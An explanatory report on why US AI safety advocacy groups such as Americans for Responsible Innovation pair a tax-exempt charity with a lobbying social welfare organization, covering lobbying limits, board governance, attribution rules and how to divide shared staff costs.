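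According to *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, by the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies, advocates specific legislative proposals and takes part in political activities, while CRI works on policy research, educational programs and what it calls issue promotion. The two may share resources under a formal legal agreement, but each spends the gifts it receives only on its own activities. CRI says they are separate because the law restricts a charity's lobbying and political work, and because separate organizations can "more effectively engage different audiences".

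The amount that ARI spends on lobbying bears out the legal reason. Siviq, which publishes data from nonprofits' returns, shows that ARI spent $2.59 million in 2024 and paid $467,500 of it to two outside lobbying firms. A charity with the same spending could have used the 501(h) election to secure a ceiling of about $280,000:

- The first $1.5 million of spending allows $225,000 of lobbying.
- The remaining $1.09 million allows 5%, or about $55,000.

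ARI's outside lobbying fees alone came to 167% of this ceiling. A charity that kept up that rate over a four-year period would lose its exemption. ARI also employed two senior vice presidents for government affairs, whose pay and benefits totaled $732,000. They must have spent some of their time lobbying too.

ARI and CRI together spent $3.55 million in 2024. A single charity that spent this much could have used only about $327,000 of it for lobbying, well short of the outside fees. ARI's lobbying that year therefore required a social welfare organization, even if ARI never endorsed a candidate.

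Each organization's activities that year fit the website's description less well. ARI reported spending $542,000 on policy research, analysis and development, the kind of work that the website describes as CRI's. The tax rules allow this, but the donors who paid for the research could not deduct their donations. CRI had no employees in 2024, according to Siviq. It spent $954,000, including a $935,000 grant to the Aspen Institute, another charity. CRI reported that it had checked the proposal and attended the events the grant paid for, to make sure the money went only to charitable purposes.

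CRI's leaders spent little time on it in 2024. Carson worked five hours a week, and Gastfriend and the chief of staff, Adam Pastrich, worked one hour each. The charity paid none of them. This was CRI's first year, and it was a short one. Holdings' *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd* dates the IRS's recognition of its tax exemption to July 2024. CRI may well have built up a research staff since then, in which case the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how the pair works now.

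According to the returns, ARI owed CRI $110,283 at the end of 2024. CRI had no employees, so the debt can't have been for staff time, and the entry doesn't include a reason. The cause could be ordinary, such as a gift sent to the wrong bank account. But if ARI never repaid the money and CRI did not treat it as a permitted grant, the charity would have subsidized a lobbying organization.

CRI also reported that it had no related organization. This may be correct, because Form 990 uses the term for organizations linked by control, and sharing a president is not enough. But someone who searched the form for CRI's sister organization could easily conclude that it had none.

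The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which developed and promoted federal legislation against catastrophic AI risks, also chose the 501(c)(4) form to gain influence, but it never had an affiliated charity. CAIP explains on its donation page that its status "enables us to have a bigger influence on policy", although donations are not tax-deductible. It estimated that it would need about $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, to restart its operations. A charity with that budget could spend up to $240,000 a year on lobbying, or 13% of the total. That limit would have been difficult for an organization whose main purpose was to get laws passed.

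There is less evidence about the Alliance for Secure AI's structure. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists three lobbyists, one of them its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser. In the last quarter of 2025 they lobbied both houses of Congress on seven measures, including the annual defense bill and the Chip Security Act. The word "Action" suggests that this is the lobbying half of a pair, but federal lobbying reports don't include a group's tax status, and a large enough charity can employ three lobbyists.

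PauseAI US, a small charity, received about $288,000 in contributions in 2024, according to Siviq. If it spent all of that and made the 501(h) election, it could spend about $57,600 on lobbying, including up to $14,400 on grassroots lobbying. These amounts wouldn't buy much advertising, but they could support a good deal of lobbying by volunteers, whose unpaid time doesn't count toward the limits. A group that relies on constituents to meet their own representatives can therefore lobby far more as a charity than one that hires lobbying firms.

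### What donors will pay for

PauseAI US became a charity partly to raise money from foundations. Holly Elmore, its executive director, first worked as an individual organizer, supported by people who gave roughly $400 to $10,000 each. These donors didn't need a deduction, so they could just as well have funded a social welfare organization. Elmore then found a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives gifts on behalf of a project without its own exemption. Elmore writes in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that the purpose was to "begin to seek grants from foundations".

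Elmore originally planned to have both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). Around the end of 2024, PauseAI US was applying for 501(c)(3) status with the 501(h) election, and Elmore was also setting up the PauseAI US Action Fund as a 501(c)(4). Elmore warned that the process could take more than a year and a half. PauseAI US got its 501(c)(3) status, but there is no clear sign that the Action Fund ever opened, and no public explanation of what happened to it.

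Cost may have been a factor. PauseAI US raised $100,000 through its fiscal sponsor and described this as more than a third of what it needed for 2025, so its budget was under $300,000. If a second organization cost $40,000 a year to run, it would have taken more than an eighth of that. Charity status did not secure support from every foundation. Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, would not support the group "for political reasons".

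ARI's charity, CRI, has done much better with large donors. It raised $4.63 million in its short first year, almost as much as the $5.24 million that ARI raised in all of 2024. At least $3.4 million of CRI's money came from donors who each gave more than 2% of the total. The pair did attract a lot of tax-deductible money, but the large donors' names are not public, so it is unclear how many were foundations that would have hesitated to fund ARI.

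That money wasn't necessarily where the founders needed it. At the end of 2024, CRI, the charity, had about $2.57 million in cash and had spent less than a quarter of what it raised. ARI had $265,000, enough for about five weeks at its average spending rate, although donors had pledged it another $3.1 million. ARI could not simply draw on the charity's account to pay its lobbyists while it waited for the pledges.

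Large funders can support social welfare organizations if they have a suitable entity to make the grants. Impala lists $16.8 million in funding for ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is apparently Open Philanthropy's channel for grants that a foundation can't easily make. ARI's total revenue from its founding to the end of 2024 was about $5.7 million, so most of the money arrived later if Impala's figure is right. That figure is also far more than the $3 million grant from 2024 that donors on the EA Forum had found, so counts based on a foundation's published grants may understate what 501(c)(4) groups receive.

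CAIP stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff in June 2025, citing a lack of funding. It kept a small reserve to review federal bills and support a grassroots network, and wanted at least six months of funding in hand, or about $900,000, before restarting in full. Its 501(c)(4) status closed off most foundation money, and it had no charity to collect that money for research and education. But ARI and Public First Action raised millions with the same status, so tax status alone can't explain why CAIP failed.

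The groups also differ in whether they accept money from the AI industry, and legal form does not explain the difference. ARI and CRI accept none. Humans in Control takes gifts from employees of leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. Public First Action accepted $20 million from Anthropic.

### Groups that have given no reason

The Secure AI Project does not appear to have explained its choice of form. Its 2024 tax return does not help, because the group received $195,025 that year and spent nothing. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, worked full time without pay. The group's mission may explain the choice. Persuading legislatures to impose particular duties on AI developers is lobbying, and a small charity that did little else would soon reach its lobbying limit.

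Public First Action has not given a reason for its choice of form either, though its funding of political committees largely explains it. It is unclear why its founders didn't fund candidates through a political committee alone. One possible motive is the donor anonymity that Transformer criticized. The group declined to discuss its donors, and one person who gave to its committees called the arrangement "pretty standard".

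The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, is a prominent advocacy group with no known lobbying affiliate. The evidence that it is a charity comes from a comment on *Stop donating to AI safety research*. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and such general warnings are not lobbying. If MIRI mostly argues about the danger and leaves lobbying on specific bills to others, it has little need for a second organization.

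## Setting up the second organization and keeping its governance separate

A charity that needs a social welfare organization can create one with a few short forms. The charity's board may authorize particular people to create it, or people close to the charity may do so without a board resolution. The steps below draw on a checklist in Schadler's 2018 edition of *The Connection* and on the IRS's current rules.

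### Forming the social welfare organization

| Step | What the founders do | Deadline or cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incorporate | File articles of incorporation, usually with the Secretary of State's office | State fee |
| 2. Write bylaws | Set out how the organization chooses directors and makes decisions | Before the first meeting |
| 3. Appoint a board | Hold a meeting to adopt the bylaws, elect officers and authorize people to sign contracts | Before the organization acts |
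| 4. Get a tax number | Send the IRS Form SS-4 | Before step 5 |
| 5. Notify the IRS | File Form 8976 online | Within 60 days of formation; $50 |
| 6. Consider asking for a ruling | File Form 1024-A | Optional; probably $600 |
| 7. Register with states | Apply for state tax exemption and make any other state filings | Varies |
| 8. Open a bank account | Use the new organization's own name and tax number | Before the first gift arrives |

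Founders can form an unincorporated association instead of a corporation. Schadler thinks a group that will work with a charity may do better to incorporate, because incorporation helps establish the legal separation that tax law requires. It also limits the directors' liability for what the organization does.

Form 8976 has the tightest federal deadline. The penalty is $20 for each day the form is late, up to $5,000, according to the IRS's *Requirement for Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. The form requires little more than a name, address, tax number, date of formation and statement of purpose. Since 9 March 2026, the IRS has accepted it only through Pay.gov, a federal payment site, so older guides may send founders to the wrong website.

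The IRS acknowledges a complete form within 60 days, but the acknowledgment is not a ruling that the organization is exempt. The form is closed to public inspection, according to Inside Political Law's *501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations Must Provide Notice to the IRS* (2016), so donors cannot look it up.

An organization that wants a ruling has to file Form 1024-A as well as Form 8976. JD Supra's *File current versions of exemption applications* gives the 2018 fee as $600. RSM's *Annual revenue procedures exempt organizations* reports that the IRS did not change its fees for exempt organizations between 2025 and 2026. A ruling gives the organization a letter to show donors and state officials, which may be worth $600 to a new group with no track record.

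However, Schadler notes that the IRS has ended its faster process for ruling on applications from groups that stayed within the 40% limit on candidate work. The limit is still useful for planning.

### When the social welfare organization comes first

A social welfare organization can also form a charity later, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did. The corporate steps are the same, but the charity applies for exemption on Form 1023. The IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?* lists a fee of $600, or $275 for Form 1023-EZ, a shorter version for small organizations.

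The charity generally has 27 months from the end of the month in which it formed to apply for tax exemption, according to DocHub's *Internal revenue form 1023-2026*. A charity formed on 10 March 2026 would have until 30 June 2028. If it applies in time, the IRS may recognize its exemption back to the day it formed, which protects its first donors' deductions.

The IRS has long allowed a social welfare organization to form and control a charity. *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, a 2000 training text by IRS staff members Thomas and Kindell, explains that the question is whether the controlling organization uses the charity for its own benefit.

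Their example of an organization that failed this test is the American Campaign Academy, a school for political campaign workers. The school grew out of a Republican committee's training program, a Republican trust provided all its money, and nearly all the graduates it placed went to Republican campaigns. The Tax Court denied it charity status in 1989 because it substantially benefited one party. An AI safety charity would run a similar risk if it trained campaign staff and placed them only with candidates its social welfare organization had endorsed.

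### Three ways to choose the boards

Whichever organization comes first, the founders have to decide who will choose the directors of each.

| Design | Who controls the mission | What Form 990 requires |
|---|---|---|
| One organization appoints the other's board | The appointing organization | Each lists the other as a related organization |
| The boards overlap in part | The shared directors, if they have a majority on both boards | Each lists the other if the overlap is large enough |
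| The boards are independent | Each board, for its own organization | Usually nothing |

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) treat two nonprofits as related if one controls the other. A nonprofit controls another if it has a continuing power to appoint or remove a majority of the other's directors, or if a majority of the other's directors are its own directors, officers, employees or agents. If four of a social welfare organization's seven directors work for the charity, the two are related, even if none of the four sits on the charity's board. If only three do, the two are not related on that ground. On a two-member board, like that of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a majority means both members.

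Two organizations with independent boards can still be related if the same people choose both boards. In one of the IRS's examples, the same 1,000 members elect the boards of two organizations, and each has to list the other as related.

An organization must report a related organization's name, address, tax number, main activity and type of exemption, along with certain transactions between the two. Schadler sees no harm in reporting the link if the two really operate separately. Founders therefore have little reason to design a board to avoid the reporting.

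Schadler sees little risk in putting the same people on both boards if the social welfare organization only lobbies. If it also works on elections, Schadler advises that some of the charity's directors, ideally a majority, should not sit on the other board. A charity with nine directors could follow this advice and still put four of them on the social welfare organization's five-member board. The charity would then control the social welfare organization for the purposes of Form 990, but five of the charity's nine directors would not be involved in the election work.

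### When the boards disagree

Suppose an AI safety charity opposes any federal law that would override state AI laws. The directors of its social welfare organization decide to support such a law in exchange for mandatory safety tests. If the charity appoints those directors, it can replace them. If the boards only overlap, the shared directors can argue against the deal but will lose the vote if they are in the minority. If the boards are independent, the charity can do little except disagree publicly, unless a contract gives it leverage.

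The most useful contract is a license to use the name. Schadler suggests one to protect the original organization in case its affiliate's board changes the mission. A charity that owns the name could end the license if its terms allow, and the social welfare organization would then have to campaign under another name.

The power to replace directors is also less secure than it looks, as the National Rifle Association (NRA) has found. The NonProfit Times' *NRA Sues NRA Foundation Alleging Funds Misappropriation* describes the NRA as a social welfare organization and the NRA Foundation as a charity. The NRA set up the Foundation in 1990 to support its charitable programs.

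In January 2026 the NRA sued the Foundation, alleging that former NRA directors had seized the charity and misused nearly $160 million, according to Insurance Journal's *NRA Sues Charity Arm After Alleged Takeover by LaPierre Allies* (2026). The complaint, quoted in Bearing Arms' *National Rifle Association Sues Sister Organization NRA Foundation* (2026), alleges that the Foundation's board amended the bylaws to end the NRA's right to appoint its trustees, so that the trustees would elect themselves.

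The courts have been slow to settle who controls the Foundation. On 24 June 2026 a federal judge kept the NRA's trademark claims but dismissed most of its other claims because they raised new questions of local law that a D.C. court should decide. The Foundation had by then renamed itself the 1791 Foundation, and it soon countersued (Petrolino, 2026, *NRA and Foundation Feud Levels Up*). The NRA took its case to the D.C. Superior Court within days (Petrolino, 2026, *National Rifle Association Files Suit in D.C. Superior Court Against Foundation*).

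Founders can reduce this risk when they write the bylaws. If one organization appoints the other's board, the governing documents should require the appointing organization's consent to any change in the appointment clause. The dispute also supports the advice about names, since the NRA could keep only its trademark claims in federal court.

### When one organization's acts count as the other's

Attribution means treating one organization's acts as the other's for tax purposes. If the IRS attributed a social welfare organization's lobbying to its paired charity, the charity could go far over its lobbying limit. Attributing even one candidate endorsement would put the charity in violation of the ban on campaign activity by charities.

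Federal tax law generally does not attribute one nonprofit's acts to the other. Mayer (2024) explains in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* that two nonprofits remain separate even if they have identical boards and share staff and offices, as long as they divide the costs reasonably.

The rule goes back to *Moline Properties v. Commissioner*, a 1943 Supreme Court case about an ordinary business. The taxpayer wanted tax law to ignore a corporation with a single owner. The Court refused, because a person who sets up a corporation for a business purpose, or has it carry on business, has to accept it as a separate taxpayer. IRS lawyers later applied this reasoning to nonprofits and concluded that a charity may form a subsidiary to do things the charity itself may not do. Thomas and Kindell observe that the rule, which hurt the taxpayer in *Moline*, tends to help exempt organizations.

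Three situations can defeat the rule:

- **The organization is a sham.** This applies if its founders created it only to avoid tax and it does no substantial business. Lobbying for social welfare counts as business here, so an organization that really lobbies is safe. One that exists only on paper might not be.
- **One organization acts as the other's agent.** Signs of this include acting in the other's name, making contracts that bind it and passing on to it the money that comes in. The Supreme Court has kept this exception narrow. In *Commissioner v. Bollinger* (1988), it accepted that a corporation was an agent because a written agreement said so and the corporation told everyone it dealt with.
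- **The two ignore the formalities.** The IRS may then treat the social welfare organization's activities as the charity's, especially if the charity also subsidizes them.

Thomas and Kindell list four conditions for avoiding the last problem. The social welfare organization must be a separate legal entity and keep its own records and bank accounts. Paid directors, officers and employees who serve both organizations must divide their time according to the work they do for each. The two organizations must also reasonably divide the cost of other shared goods, services and facilities.

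A federal court applied similar standards in *Center on Corporate Responsibility v. Shultz* (1973). The Center was a charity with a taxable sister organization, which took part in shareholder votes that the IRS thought improper for a charity. All four of the sister's directors also sat on the Center's 16-member board, and the two organizations shared an office and some staff. The court still upheld the Center's exemption. The organizations had separate bank accounts and presented themselves as separate, and any help the Center gave its sister was insubstantial. The court also noted that the IRS had allowed the American Civil Liberties Union and its charity to have the same directors and officers.

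The four conditions do not have the force of law. UT Law CLE's *Summary of Issues for Affiliated Organizations*, a checklist for lawyers, points out that the training text is not a precedent. But the conditions closely match the IRS practice that the Supreme Court described in *Regan*. Mayer thinks the Court's decisions strongly indicate that the First Amendment requires the government to allow such pairs.

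Mayer also explains how the rule could change. If the only reason to limit a charity's politics is to keep deductible gifts from paying for it, separate bank accounts are enough. But if politics is incompatible with being a charity, Congress would have a reason to count a close affiliate's political work against the charity. Similarly, election law usually treats an outside group's spending as a contribution if the group coordinates it with a candidate, even though the candidate doesn't control the group.

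In August 2023 the House tax committee said it was concerned about the relationships between charities and social welfare organizations. But Mayer concludes that a new attribution rule would survive in court only if the Supreme Court abandoned its current view. Founders can reasonably rely on the existing rule.

### Records of separate decisions

A pair should be able to show which organization made each decision and which one paid for it. The main records are:

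- Separate minutes for each board, with the names of those present and a clear start and end to each meeting.
- A signed document for any decision that a board makes without meeting.
- Separate accounts, bank statements and tax returns.
- Written contracts for anything the two share, including the cost-sharing agreement, any lease and any license for the name.
- Each director's yearly disclosure of other positions, including a seat on the other board.

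Contracts are easy to neglect when the same people run both organizations. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations* warns that sharing resources without a written agreement makes it more likely that one organization's activities will be attributed to the other, and can expose one to the other's debts and lawsuits. The UT Law CLE checklist advises that an organization without its own website should not list its affiliate's on its tax forms.

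Each board also has to make its own organization's lobbying decisions, including how much to budget and which bills to support. A charity may control a social welfare organization that lobbies, so the charity's directors can discuss what they would like the other organization to do, but that organization's board should still hold its own vote.

A charity must keep more distance from its affiliate's election work. Thomas and Kindell treat the time of a charity's officers and directors as one of the charity's assets, so those officers and directors may not use it to run an affiliate's campaign work. They advise that the charity's minutes and memos should show no sign that it directs this work. This also limits the charity's power to replace the affiliate's directors. If it removed them over an endorsement, the minutes of that meeting would be strong evidence that the charity was directing the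 endorsements.

State officials may demand more than the IRS does. In 2020 the District of Columbia sued the NRA and its charity, the NRA Foundation, alleging that the Foundation failed to operate independently and put the NRA's interests first, including by making it multimillion-dollar loans (D.C. Office of the Attorney General, *AG Racine Sues NRA Foundation for Diverting Charitable Funds*). Both organizations denied the claims and settled in 2024 without admitting liability.

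The settlement, D.C. Superior Court's *Consent Judgment* (2024), shows what a regulator wanted from a charity it thought was dominated by an affiliate. The Foundation had to train its directors every year, set up an audit committee whose members took no pay from either organization, and keep the right to refuse the NRA's grant requests. If its board approved a transaction involving a conflict of interest, the directors without a conflict had to record their reasons. These terms bind only the NRA and its Foundation, and only until the end of 2026 or April 2027, but another pair of organizations could adopt most of them cheaply.

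In a primer for nonprofits with several legal entities, NLA warns that boards and staff may come to think of the two organizations as one. It recommends regular training and a named person responsible for making sure both organizations follow their agreement.

### Identical boards that meet on the same afternoon

Suppose the same five people direct an AI safety charity and its social welfare organization. At 2:00 one afternoon, they meet as the charity's board and approve a budget for research on testing AI models. They adjourn at 3:00, and at 3:10 they meet as the social welfare organization's board and vote to lobby for a bill that would require such tests.

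This arrangement should be safe if the two organizations also keep separate accounts and divide their costs. Schadler says back-to-back meetings like these are acceptable if each board adjourns and keeps its own minutes. Any of the five who are paid directors should also record how much of the afternoon they spent on each organization.

The separation between the two organizations is much weaker if a single set of minutes covers both boards' meetings and says that "the board" agreed to lobby for a bill, because they could not then show which organization made the decision. If the charity's staff did the lobbying and the social welfare organization didn't pay for their time, the IRS would have good grounds to attribute the lobbying to the charity.

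Now suppose the five also want to endorse a Senate candidate. If they agree on the endorsement at 2:40, during the charity's meeting, they have already used the charity's time to plan campaign work, and a formal vote at 3:30 does not change that. If they first raise it at 3:30, the charity's records will show no campaign planning. Thomas and Kindell say that without documents or an insider's testimony, the IRS would find it difficult to prove that the charity directed the endorsement. But all five would have to keep their two roles separate in every conversation and email, which is a good reason to follow the advice to have different directors.

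A loan from the charity to the social welfare organization is even harder. Under rules like the NRA Foundation's, directors with a conflict of interest may not vote on it. All five of the charity's directors also sit on the borrower's board, so the charity might have nobody left who could approve the loan. The charity could add two or three directors who have no seat on the other board and let them decide as a committee.

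## Sharing staff and dividing costs

A pair needs two boards but can share one staff. Schadler says that everyone who works for the social welfare organization may be employed by the charity, or the other way around, and that the two may share offices and equipment. The social welfare organization must pay at least its full share of the cost. Any part of that share it doesn't pay is a subsidy from the charity, unless the charity makes it a permitted grant.

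The rule includes "at least" because only underpayment is dangerous. A social welfare organization that pays too little has used the charity's deductible gifts for its own work, while any overpayment is a gift to the charity, which is allowed. Schadler therefore advises the organization to overpay when in doubt. Overpaying uses nondeductible money, which is usually harder to raise, and adding 10% to a $95,000 bill takes $9,500 away from lobbying.

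The IRS has published little about how to calculate each organization's share of costs. Thomas and Kindell include dividing shared time and costs among their conditions for keeping a pair separate, but they give no formula. A 2002 IRS training text says the right method depends on the facts and must meet an "arm's length" standard, meaning terms that two unconnected organizations might accept. The more exact rules that pairs follow, such as formulas and payment deadlines, come mostly from lawyers' advice.

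### Three ways to employ shared staff

| | One employer bills the other | Two part-time jobs | Common paymaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal employer | One organization, usually the charity | Each, for its own hours | Both at once |
| Who pays the employee | The employer | Each organization separately | One organization, for both |
| Social Security tax limit | Applies once | Applies to each job separately | Applies once |
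| Benefits | The employer's plans | Each organization's own plans | Depends on the plans' terms |
| Main drawback | The charity pays first and waits for repayment | More paperwork and sometimes more tax | The pair has to pass a legal test |

A charity that already has a payroll, an accountant and a benefits plan will usually find it easiest to remain the only employer and bill its affiliate for the time staff spend on the affiliate's work. Each employee gets one paycheck and one set of benefits, and the bill includes a share of both. Schadler advises checking that the health plan, retirement plan and insurance policies cover people who spend part of their time on another organization's work.

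If an employee holds a part-time job at each organization, neither has to reimburse the other for salary, but the hours worked for each have to stay close to the contracts. Nonprofit Law Blog gives the example of an employee paid by a charity for 30 hours a week and by its affiliate for 10. If that employee spends 25 hours lobbying in the week of a Senate vote, the charity has paid for 15 of them. The 10-hour job may also fall short of a retirement plan's minimum hours.

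Employing the same person at both organizations can also increase payroll tax. Employers pay Social Security tax of 6.2% on each employee's wages up to an annual limit, which was $128,400 in 2018. If a charity paid an employee $120,000 that year and its affiliate paid the same employee $40,000, neither salary reached the limit, so the two organizations owed tax on the full $160,000. A single employer would have owed tax on only $128,400, saving $1,959. The employee could claim back the excess employee tax, but the employers could not claim back theirs. The limit has risen, so the saving now begins at higher combined salaries.

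A common paymaster avoids the extra tax. Both organizations employ the person, but one of them pays all the wages and handles the payroll taxes as if it were the only employer. The IRS allows this for two nonprofits if they pass any one of these tests:

- At least half of one organization's directors are also directors of the other, or the people who hold at least half the power to choose one board hold more than half the power to choose the other.
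- At least half of one organization's officers are also officers of the other.
- At least 30% of one organization's employees also work for the other.

A pair that shares exactly half its directors can use a common paymaster, but that overlap alone does not make them related organizations on Form 990, which requires a majority. The employee must also do substantial work for each organization, so the arrangement can't cover a researcher who works only for the charity or a lobbyist who works only for the affiliate. Schadler says the two organizations must name the paymaster in writing and keep the document with their accounting records.

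Charities are exempt from federal unemployment tax but social welfare organizations are not, so a charity that acts as common paymaster has to report and pay the tax on wages for the affiliate's work. The tax is 6% of the first $7,000 of an employee's wages, minus a credit for state unemployment tax of up to 5.4% of the same wages. If one organization pays the state tax and the other pays the federal tax, they lose the credit. This can cost them up to $378 per employee a year, but they can easily avoid it by having the same organization pay both taxes. It is less clear whether the charity owes the tax when it is the only employer and bills its affiliate. Schadler says only that the charity "may" owe it on the affiliate's share.

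The social welfare organization can also be the employer. NLA notes that some groups do this, especially those that work on elections, to limit the charity's exposure. The charity then pays for the work it receives and has no staff to lend. But the social welfare organization must have enough money to cover the whole payroll until the charity pays.

### Campaign work by a charity's employees

A charity can safely lend its staff to an affiliate for lobbying if the affiliate pays for them, but payment may not be enough for campaign work. In *Private Letter Ruling 202005020*, which the IRS released in January 2020, a charity that ran a healthcare system wanted its for-profit subsidiary to set up a political action committee. Neither the subsidiary nor the committee would have its own employees. The charity's employees would do the work and record their hours, and the subsidiary would reimburse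 the charity.

The IRS ruled that the charity would be intervening in campaigns even if it were fully reimbursed. Its employees would be raising campaign money at its offices during business hours, which made the work "inseparable" from the charity's operations. The IRS was not persuaded by the contract's statement that they counted as the subsidiary's employees while doing this work, because most of the subsidiary's directors also worked for the charity and nobody had explained who would supervise the staff differently. It also noted that the contract set no limits on services that a charity may not perform.

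The ruling surprised lawyers because the IRS had approved a similar cost-sharing agreement in 2011. An article in the National Law Review compares the two cases. In the 2011 case, a healthcare charity formed a social welfare organization that ran two political action committees, and most of its directors came from the charity or related organizations. The IRS did not treat the committees' work as the charity's. In the 2020 case, however, the subsidiary was a company that the charity wholly owned, and the charity planned to compile a special list of its employees so the committee could ask them for money.

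Venable's *IRS Private Letter Ruling on Nonprofit and PAC Raises Concerns* (2020), a law firm's analysis, reports that an IRS attorney later said publicly that the result depended heavily on the facts. A private letter ruling binds the IRS only toward the taxpayer who asked for it, and an AI safety pair looks more like the 2011 case. But a charity employee who drafts endorsements in the charity's office would raise the same problem in any pair. Nonprofit Law Blog describes two positions on selling services to an affiliate. The more aggressive one is that a charity may sell any service at full price, and the conservative one is that it should sell only services it could carry out for itself.

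A social welfare organization that wants to endorse candidates can follow the conservative position by hiring just one employee or consultant for that work, while still sharing the charity's policy staff for lobbying.

### The Alliance for Justice's sample agreement

A cost-sharing agreement settles these questions in writing. The Alliance for Justice's *Sample Agreement*, a template from 2012, is for a charity that employs the staff and a social welfare organization that uses them:

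| Clause | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Staff | The charity lends its employees when its own work doesn't occupy them |
| 1.2 Office and equipment | The affiliate may use them while its activities fit the charity's purposes and goals |
| 2.1 Direct costs | The affiliate repays what the charity spends on its behalf, and buys directly from suppliers where it can |
| 2.2 Salaries and benefits | The affiliate's share follows time sheets or other reasonable records |
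| 2.3 Overhead | The affiliate pays a percentage equal to its share of all staff hours |
| 2.4 Joint fundraising | The affiliate's share of the cost matches its share of the money raised |
| 2.5 Payment | At least quarterly, on detailed invoices, with 1% monthly interest on amounts over 30 days in arrears |
| 2.6 IRS disagreement | The affiliate makes up any underpayment the IRS finds, and covers any tax the charity owes on the payments |
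| 2.7 New rules | The two amend the formula if an adviser says it no longer meets IRS requirements |
| 3 Name | The affiliate may use the charity's trademarks while the agreement lasts |
| 4 Mailing list | The two exchange names, and the affiliate pays for any shortfall after two years |
| 5.1 Ending | Either side may end the agreement with 30 days' written notice |
| 5.2 Changes | Both sides must sign them |
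| 5.5 Start | The agreement covers costs from a date that the parties fill in |

Clause 5.1 gives the charity more power than it may appear to. If the charity ends the agreement, the social welfare organization loses its license to the name and has 30 days to find new staff and a new office. Founders who want the charity to have that power can keep the clause as written. If they want the social welfare organization to survive a disagreement, they could require longer notice, perhaps until the end of a legislative session.

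Clause 2.6 addresses whether to charge cost or fair market value for shared staff and facilities. The IRS's 2002 text refers to paying fair market value, while most of the template calculates cost. The two are usually close for salaries but can differ for space. A charity that bought its building decades ago may have very low costs, so Nonprofit Law Blog's article on sharing resources suggests that an owner consider charging market rent. Clause 2.6 also covers the risk that the IRS taxes the charity's receipts as unrelated business income. A charity that bills only its costs makes no profit on the work, so there should be little to tax.

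The template needs some additions. It doesn't prohibit the charity's employees from doing campaign work for the affiliate, and the IRS criticized the agreement in the 2020 ruling for a similar omission. It also sets no deadline for time sheets and doesn't explain how to settle the last bill after the agreement ends. A sentence in the trademark clause is incomplete, which is one good reason to have a lawyer read the document before signing.

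NLA recommends attaching a one-page summary in plain English that lists what staff have to do each month, and reviewing the agreement every year.

### Time records

Time sheets provide most of the numbers for the invoice. Schadler's sample has a column for each organization and another for a political action committee. Employees enter their hours each day with a code for the activity. Separate codes cover education, direct lobbying, grass roots lobbying, administration, fundraising and several kinds of election work.

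The column determines which organization pays, and the code shows whether the charity's own hours count toward its lobbying limit. If a policy director lobbies for the charity on Monday and for its affiliate on Tuesday, the charity counts Monday's hours toward its limit and bills the affiliate for Tuesday's.

Schadler thinks that an employee who consistently divides the week in the same way may be able to stop keeping time sheets if the pair has documented the percentage. That could suit a bookkeeper who spends one day a week on the affiliate's accounts, but not a policy director, whose work varies with what legislators do. For support staff, Schadler suggests any sensible measure, such as the number of calls a receptionist answers for each organization during a trial period. None of these shortcuts comes from a precise IRS rule.

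People dislike recording their time, and NLA warns that it is easy to get sloppy. The most common shortcut is to copy the budgeted percentage onto every time sheet. Those time sheets show only how the pair expected employees to divide their time, so they are weak evidence if an examiner compares them with a calendar that shows many meetings in Congress. The IRS tells its examiners to look for shared employees and for transfers between related organizations that don't appear to represent wages. With invoices that list each employee's hours, the pair can document which employees it shares and show that the transfers covered their wages.

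### Direct costs and shared costs

A direct cost is one that the pair can trace to a particular organization, such as a lobbyist's flight to Sacramento or the hours on a time sheet. The pair has to use a formula to divide shared costs, or overhead, such as rent, insurance, internet access and general office supplies. Since formulas are approximate, it makes sense to treat a cost as direct whenever it is easy to track. For example, many photocopiers can count each organization's pages, and each organization can hire a consultant under its own contract.

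Suppose that a charity employs a policy director at a total cost of $200,000 a year. The director works 1,800 hours and records 450 of them for the social welfare organization. The charity's overhead is $300,000. Its whole staff works 18,000 hours, including 2,700 for the social welfare organization. Under the sample agreement, the bill looks like this:

| Cost | Total | Social welfare organization's share | Amount owed |
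|---|---|---|---|
| Policy director | $200,000 | 450 of 1,800 hours (25%) | $50,000 |
| Overhead | $300,000 | 2,700 of 18,000 hours (15%) | $45,000 |
| **Total** | **$500,000** | | **$95,000** |

If the two organizations had estimated that the affiliate used 10% of everything, it would have paid $20,000 for the director and $30,000 for overhead, or $50,000 in total. The charity would have subsidized the affiliate by $45,000. The overhead estimate would have been close, but the estimate for the director would have been less than half the true figure. Senior policy staff often do more of the lobbying than their colleagues, so a single percentage for the whole office is likely to understate the affiliate's share of their time.

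The $95,000 covers only the director's pay. The charity must also bill for the remaining 2,250 hours, which other employees worked. At the director's rate of about $111 an hour, their time would add $250,000 and bring the bill to $345,000.

The sample agreement's overhead formula can also undercharge the affiliate, because it divides the affiliate's hours by the hours of all staff, including administrators who serve both organizations. Suppose that two of the charity's ten employees do only administrative work and charge none of their time to either organization. Without their 3,600 hours, the affiliate accounts for 2,700 of 14,400 hours, or 18.75%, and owes $56,250 for overhead. Counting them, as the formula does, reduces the charge by $11,250. A careful pair would leave administrators' hours out of the calculation.

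Flat rates can hide similar errors. The charity in the 2020 ruling planned to add 20% to its direct costs to cover overhead, because overhead was about 20% of its total costs. If overhead is $20 of every $100 in total costs, direct costs are $80, and adding 20% of that recovers only $16. Recovering the full $20 would have required adding 25%. The IRS did not comment on this, since it rejected the arrangement for other reasons.

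A subsidy can also count against the charity's lobbying limit. Treasury gives an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, just before the section *Exempt purpose expenditures*. An employee who costs $100,000, including overhead, spends a quarter of the time working for a charity and three quarters working for another organization. Treasury treats the charity as having transferred $25,000 to the other organization, which implies that the charity paid $50,000 when its share was $25,000. The other organization spent $5,000 on grass roots lobbying and $25,000 on direct lobbying, so the charity must count $5,000 of the transfer as grass roots lobbying and the remaining $20,000 as direct lobbying.

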